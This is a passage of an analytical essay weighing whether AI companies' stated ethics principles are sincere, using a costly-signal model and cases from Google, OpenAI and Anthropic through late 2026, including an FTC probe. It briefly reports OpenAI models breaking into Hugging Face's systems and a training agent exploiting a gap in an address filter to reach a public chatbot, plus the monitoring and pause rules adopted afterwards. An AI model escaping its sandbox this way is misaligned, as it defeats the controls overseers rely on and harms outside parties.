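Some critics think people should stop using the companies' moral vocabulary altogether. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) object to the middle position that AI does harm but can be used responsibly. They find that people who hold this position often take criticism of a product as an attack on its users, or complain about the critic's tone. Others reply that the critic flies on aeroplanes, or say that they know how to use chatbots with care.

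These are real faults in how people argue, but someone could commit all of them and still be right that a particular use is harmless.

Bender and Muldowney's better point is that the word "AI" lumps together unrelated technologies. Software that turns scanned pages into text is useful to historians and journalists, and it existed long before chatbots. A company that sells chatbots benefits when people count such software as a success for "AI". Bender and Muldowney advise people to name the technology they mean, ask what need it meets, and consider other ways to meet that need. They think anyone who calls the industry's products "not all bad" is "carrying water" for it.

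The best reply is that their own advice involves the judgment they want people to stop making. They suggest that journalists ask whether a result is valuable enough to outweigh "the ethical problems of using these tools". For some tools and stories it might be, and journalists would then need a word for that use, most obviously "ethical". So the disagreement is mostly about how often the value outweighs the problems, and giving up the word would not settle that.

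Many people also have no choice about using the technology. A nurse may wish her hospital had not bought software that writes up her conversations with patients, but she still needs to know who checks the notes, whether patients can refuse, and who is to blame for a mistake. If she cannot say that some ways of using the software are more responsible than others, she can only ask for its removal, which she may not get.

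Bender and Muldowney are right to distrust the phrase "responsible use" when a company says it, because it shifts attention from what the company sells to how the customer behaves. The phrase also implies that the product will be used. People can still use the word "responsible" while refusing a product, as the campaigners against police facial recognition did. A hospital that calls its own use of AI responsible should be able to name something it decided not to buy.

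## What companies did when their principles cost them

A company that sells AI can show that it means its principles by turning down money, and since 2018 several have had the chance.

A costly signal is an act that is evidence of sincerity because an insincere actor would not accept the loss it involves. For example, a baker who promises fresh bread gives little evidence of sincerity by painting the promise on his window. Throwing out day-old loaves that he could have sold is stronger evidence, unless so many customers admire him for it that he profits overall.

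### What each view predicts

Suppose keeping a promise costs a company c and brings it b in reputation, customers and contented staff. Suppose the company would also give up to v for the principle itself, even if nobody were watching. It keeps the promise if b + v is greater than c.

If the principle is a smokescreen, v is zero. If the company has mixed motives, v is small, and if it is sincere, v is large. With b set at $50 million, three invented companies would behave like this:

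| Cost of keeping the promise | Smokescreen (v = 0) | Mixed motives (v = $100 million) | Sincere (v = $1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| $80 million | Drops it | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| $500 million | Drops it | Drops it | Keeps it |
| $5 billion | Drops it | Drops it | Drops it |

An observer learns nothing from the top and bottom rows, because all three companies do the same thing in each. In general, an observer can learn from a kept promise only if the company lost more than it gained by keeping it, and from a broken promise only if a sincere company would have kept it. A sincere company may also drop a promise that no longer does any good, since v depends on what the promise achieves, but an insincere company can give the same excuse.

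### Google's pledge on weapons

Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, embarrassed Google in 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against it, and around a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would let the contract lapse. It also published a list of things it would not build, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It kept the right to do other work for armed forces, such as cybersecurity.

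Leaked emails showed Google had expected Maven to grow from $15 million to as much as $250 million a year. Even the larger figure was less than 0.2% of its parent company's revenue, and Google risked losing engineers it could not easily replace, so a company without principles might have made the same pledge. That October Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, saying it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. But it also said it lacked some of the required certifications, and most observers expected Amazon to win.

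In February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis and a colleague explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. Hassabis had reportedly made a ban on military use a condition of selling DeepMind to Google in 2014. Margaret Mitchell, whom Google had fired four years earlier, said the company would probably now work on technology that can kill people. In July the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

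Google's stated reason may be honest, since many people changed their views on military AI after Russia invaded Ukraine. The contract alone is a poor explanation, because $200 million is trivial to Google, though the company may have hoped for much more. Its employees had also lost some of their power. In 2018 they could frighten management by threatening to leave, but in April 2024 Google fired dozens of them after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In the terms used above, c had probably risen and b had fallen.

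### OpenAI's promise of computing power

When OpenAI announced its superalignment team in July 2023, it promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the problem of controlling AI much more capable than people. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team.

Advanced chips were scarce, and a chip the team was using could not also run ChatGPT or train the next model. But the promise should have become easier to keep, because OpenAI's computing capacity grew more than ninefold between 2023 and 2025. A fixed amount equal to 20% of the 2023 capacity would have been about 2% of the capacity two years later.

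Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. That August, Sam Altman said the 20% was for safety efforts across the company.

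The original announcement partly supports Altman, because it said OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, but it promised the computing power for one problem. If making today's chatbot more polite also counts, a company can reach 20% by relabelling work it already does. Critics think the promise had by then served its purpose of attracting good publicity and researchers. It may also have been sincere when Sutskever helped make it, but he lost most of his influence after he voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and Altman returned.

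### Anthropic's scaling policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sorted models into levels of danger and set out the protections each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outpaced the protections, and to resume only when the protections had caught up. This was a much bigger promise than Google's or OpenAI's, because Anthropic could lose its place among the leading developers during a long pause.

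Anthropic kept some of the policy's cheaper requirements. In May 2025 it switched on stronger protections for a new model, Claude Opus 4, including software that blocks requests for help with biological weapons. Amodei later wrote that such filters made up close to 5% of the cost of running some models. But about a week before the release, Anthropic had relaxed the policy's security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle model weights.

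Anthropic dropped the central promise in February 2026. The third version of its policy separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and put most of the stricter measures in the second category. Anthropic would now consider delaying a model if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In return, it promised more regular risk reports, with some outside review. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping while its competitors carried on.

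That could well be true, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. The 2024 version of the policy allowed for them by letting Anthropic lower its protections if a less careful rival reached the same level of danger. Chris Painter of METR, the evaluator that now has desks at Anthropic, told Time the change suggested that methods for managing risk were not keeping up with capabilities. If so, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause in roughly the circumstances the promise was meant for. Karpf expects Anthropic to revise Amodei's later proposals too, whenever they get in its way.

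### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In the same week, Anthropic accepted heavy losses to keep a different principle. Its Pentagon contract ruled out using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, decided that AI suppliers must accept any lawful use. He gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree.

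Anthropic knew beforehand that refusing could cost it far more than the contract. Hegseth had threatened to declare the company a "supply-chain risk", which would stop military contractors from using its models in their Pentagon work. The government usually reserves that label for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. Amodei replied that the company could not "in good conscience" agree. Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth applied the label. Anthropic's finance chief later told a court that the government's measures could reduce that year's revenue by billions of dollars. The company's annualised revenue had been about $14 billion in February.

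Anthropic sued, and in March a judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public statements. In April an appeals court in Washington left a related order in force while it considered the case.

The Pentagon said it had no plans for either of the uses Anthropic had forbidden, and that a supplier should not decide what the armed forces may lawfully do. Opponents of military AI objected that the limits were narrow. Anthropic was willing to help with intelligence and planning, its ban on mass surveillance protected only Americans, and Amodei's main argument against fully autonomous weapons was that current models were too unreliable.

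The refusal also had benefits. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, went to the top of Apple's American app chart within days, and hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter of support. If Amodei had given in, some of his staff might have quit. But Anthropic could not have counted on these benefits, and the threat was explicit, so a company that cared only about money would probably have signed and looked for softer wording. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours. It said the deal contained similar limits, but Altman admitted a few days later that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI amended it.

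### OpenAI's two pauses

That summer OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's computers. OpenAI had not promised to stop work after such an incident, but its *AI policy window* promised to argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop, "even if that means slowing the advancement of model ...".

On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and had also put its largest training run on hold. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and that OpenAI would not pass this on to customers. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious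 activity, and staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

A month later, on September 20, an AI agent escaped again. During a training task that was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, it found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a system can look up, and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped the run and then paused all training, testing and use of software tools for its most capable models. OpenAI said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and had people attack the system to find other gaps. The pause ended on October 1.

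These pauses slowed OpenAI in a close race, and the second was broader than repairing one filter required. But a chemical plant also shuts down for a while after a leak, whatever its owners think of the environment. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits and new laws. OpenAI also decided for itself when to start again.

Anthropic said in August that it did not need to slow down, but on September 12 Amodei wrote that companies must. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents could do. But the only step Anthropic took by itself was to let in evaluators. The slowdown depended on other companies joining, and Amodei thought a coordinated one would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If he is right, agreeing to it would not be a costly signal. He later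 promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new model to improve the next one, which was a small sacrifice but one it could make alone.

### Two share sales

Anthropic and OpenAI both filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. In September, Sam Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, saying that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

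Altman had reasons besides safety to delay OpenAI's listing. Stan (2026), in *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*, points out that 2027 had been the likely date for months, and that the explanation had changed from the share price to the company's readiness and then to safety. In June Altman was reportedly holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, and SpaceX's shares had just fallen after its own sale. 黄 (2026), in *Anthropic抢跑纳斯达克，OpenAI不来了*, an article on the Chinese site Huxiu, adds that OpenAI's finance chief had privately doubted whether its slowing revenue growth could support some $600 billion of planned spending on servers. OpenAI could also afford to wait, because it had raised about $122 billion in March. Altman may be sincere about safety, but a 2026 listing was already unlikely, so he gave up little by ruling it out.

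Anthropic went ahead with its IPO and priced its shares at $83, above the planned range. That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company completed the largest share sale in history on November 19, raising $81.3 billion. In a video for investors, Amodei spoke of "an age of miracles" and said the company had to manage the technology's risks carefully.

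Karpf, writing in September, believed that Amodei's fears were genuine but came second to his commercial ambitions: "He is not worried enough to delay going public." Anthropic had raised $65 billion privately in May, so it did not urgently need cash. But it had never promised not to sell shares, and it is unclear that waiting would have made anyone safer. A listed company has to tell investors about its risks, which helps the public, but it also acquires shareholders who may object the next time it turns down a contract.

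### The cases side by side

| Case | Price of the principle | What the company did | Views that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge on weapons | Small in 2018, probably larger by 2025 | Kept it for more than six years, then removed it | Smokescreen or mixed motives |
| OpenAI's 20% of computing power | High at first, falling each year | Apparently never delivered it to the team, then reinterpreted it | Smokescreen or mixed motives |
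| Anthropic's filters | Close to 5% of running costs for some models | Kept them | Any |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Possibly its place in the race | Replaced it with a weaker one | Any |
| Anthropic's limits on military use | A contract worth up to $200 million, and perhaps billions in other revenue | Kept them | Sincere, or mixed motives with a fairly large v |
| OpenAI's pauses | Two short delays, and about 20% more computing on the work it monitors | Paused both times | Any |
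| OpenAI's share sale | Unclear, perhaps nothing | Postponed it | Any |
| Anthropic's share sale | Delay to a sale that raised $81.3 billion | Went ahead | Any, since it had made no promise |

Only three of the eight rows help distinguish the views. Google and OpenAI dropped promises that companies of their size could probably have afforded to keep, which counts against their sincerity. Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon counts against the idea that its principles are only a smokescreen. But it does not show that Anthropic would keep a promise that threatened its position in the AI race, and Anthropic dropped the one such promise it had made.

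Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to hold back something that later became valuable to their business, and none of the three promises survived in its original form. This pattern in the kind of promise is more useful than the explanation that every company had mixed motives, which fits the whole table partly because "mixed" covers any v between nothing and a great deal. Anthropic may have had the best excuse, since pausing alone might have achieved nothing. But whether it was insincere or just outnumbered makes little difference to anyone relying on the pause.

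OpenAI looks better in 2026 than it did in 2024. Its pauses could mean that its leaders became more worried, or that looking careless became riskier for the company after its models attacked another company.

### What a sacrifice can't prove

Reputation complicates all of these cases. Amodei says that Anthropic has always tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete", so that others have to copy whoever is most careful. If this strategy works, the reputational benefit of careful behaviour will cover its cost. Observers will then learn less about a company's sincerity from its good behaviour, but they will also have less need to know whether it is sincere, as long as customers keep rewarding that behaviour.

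Companies also have a lot of control over which cases outsiders hear about. OpenAI announced its own pauses, but its staff revealed that the superalignment team was short of chips. A company is likely to publicise its sacrifices and keep quiet about projects it should have stopped but did not, which makes the public record too flattering. Secrecy can also hide sacrifices, since a company that turns down a customer may be unable to name the customer.

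Finally, people within a company can value its principles differently. The company can therefore drop a principle without anyone changing their mind, if the people who held it leave or are outvoted. Google's engineers forced the weapons pledge on managers who had wanted the contract. Leike wanted the chips that his employer gave to other teams. Altman says OpenAI's odd structure, in which a nonprofit controls a business, exists so that it can make decisions "not obviously in the interest of our business and our shareholders". Anthropic has a trust with the power to choose directors, for a similar reason. These arrangements matter most when investors would lose a lot of money, and Anthropic has had public shareholders for only a few weeks.

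### The FTC investigation

A court can ask whether a company's public statements were true without knowing what the company would have given up for a principle. The FTC began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and confirmed the investigation on September 30. Ruberry (2026), in *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, notes that this was the day after the White House accord on self-regulation.

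On October 14 the FTC sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents about security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC also asked for marketing materials, which would let it compare what the companies told customers with what they knew.

Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead, so it can avoid the question of motive that makes most accusations of ethics washing hard to settle.

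It still needs a claim specific enough to be false. "We take safety seriously" reaches millions of customers but could describe almost anything. OpenAI's assumption that its model could not reach the live internet was specific and wrong, but OpenAI made it in a technical safety argument, and few people subscribe to ChatGPT because of such arguments. A claim that a chatbot is safe for children is a better target, because parents rely on it and investigators can test it. On the day of the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety. That case may produce a ruling on safety claims before the FTC does.

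Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) notes that such investigations can lead to civil penalties. A first deception usually leads to an order to stop, with fines if the company disobeys. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 after breaking promises about privacy, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating it. A similar order about AI safety could expose a company to fines for breaking a promise it had made voluntarily.

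The investigation is not evidence that either company deceived anyone. The administration had been in a public fight with Anthropic since February, and the company warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. On October 26, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies also received such demands, though the agency named only Anthropic. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models' design.

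By early December the FTC had not publicly accused either company of breaking the law. The documents it collects could eventually show what AI executives said to one another while they were reassuring the public, as lawsuits did with tobacco executives. But the FTC generally has to keep such documents confidential during an investigation, so outsiders may not see them unless it takes a company to court.
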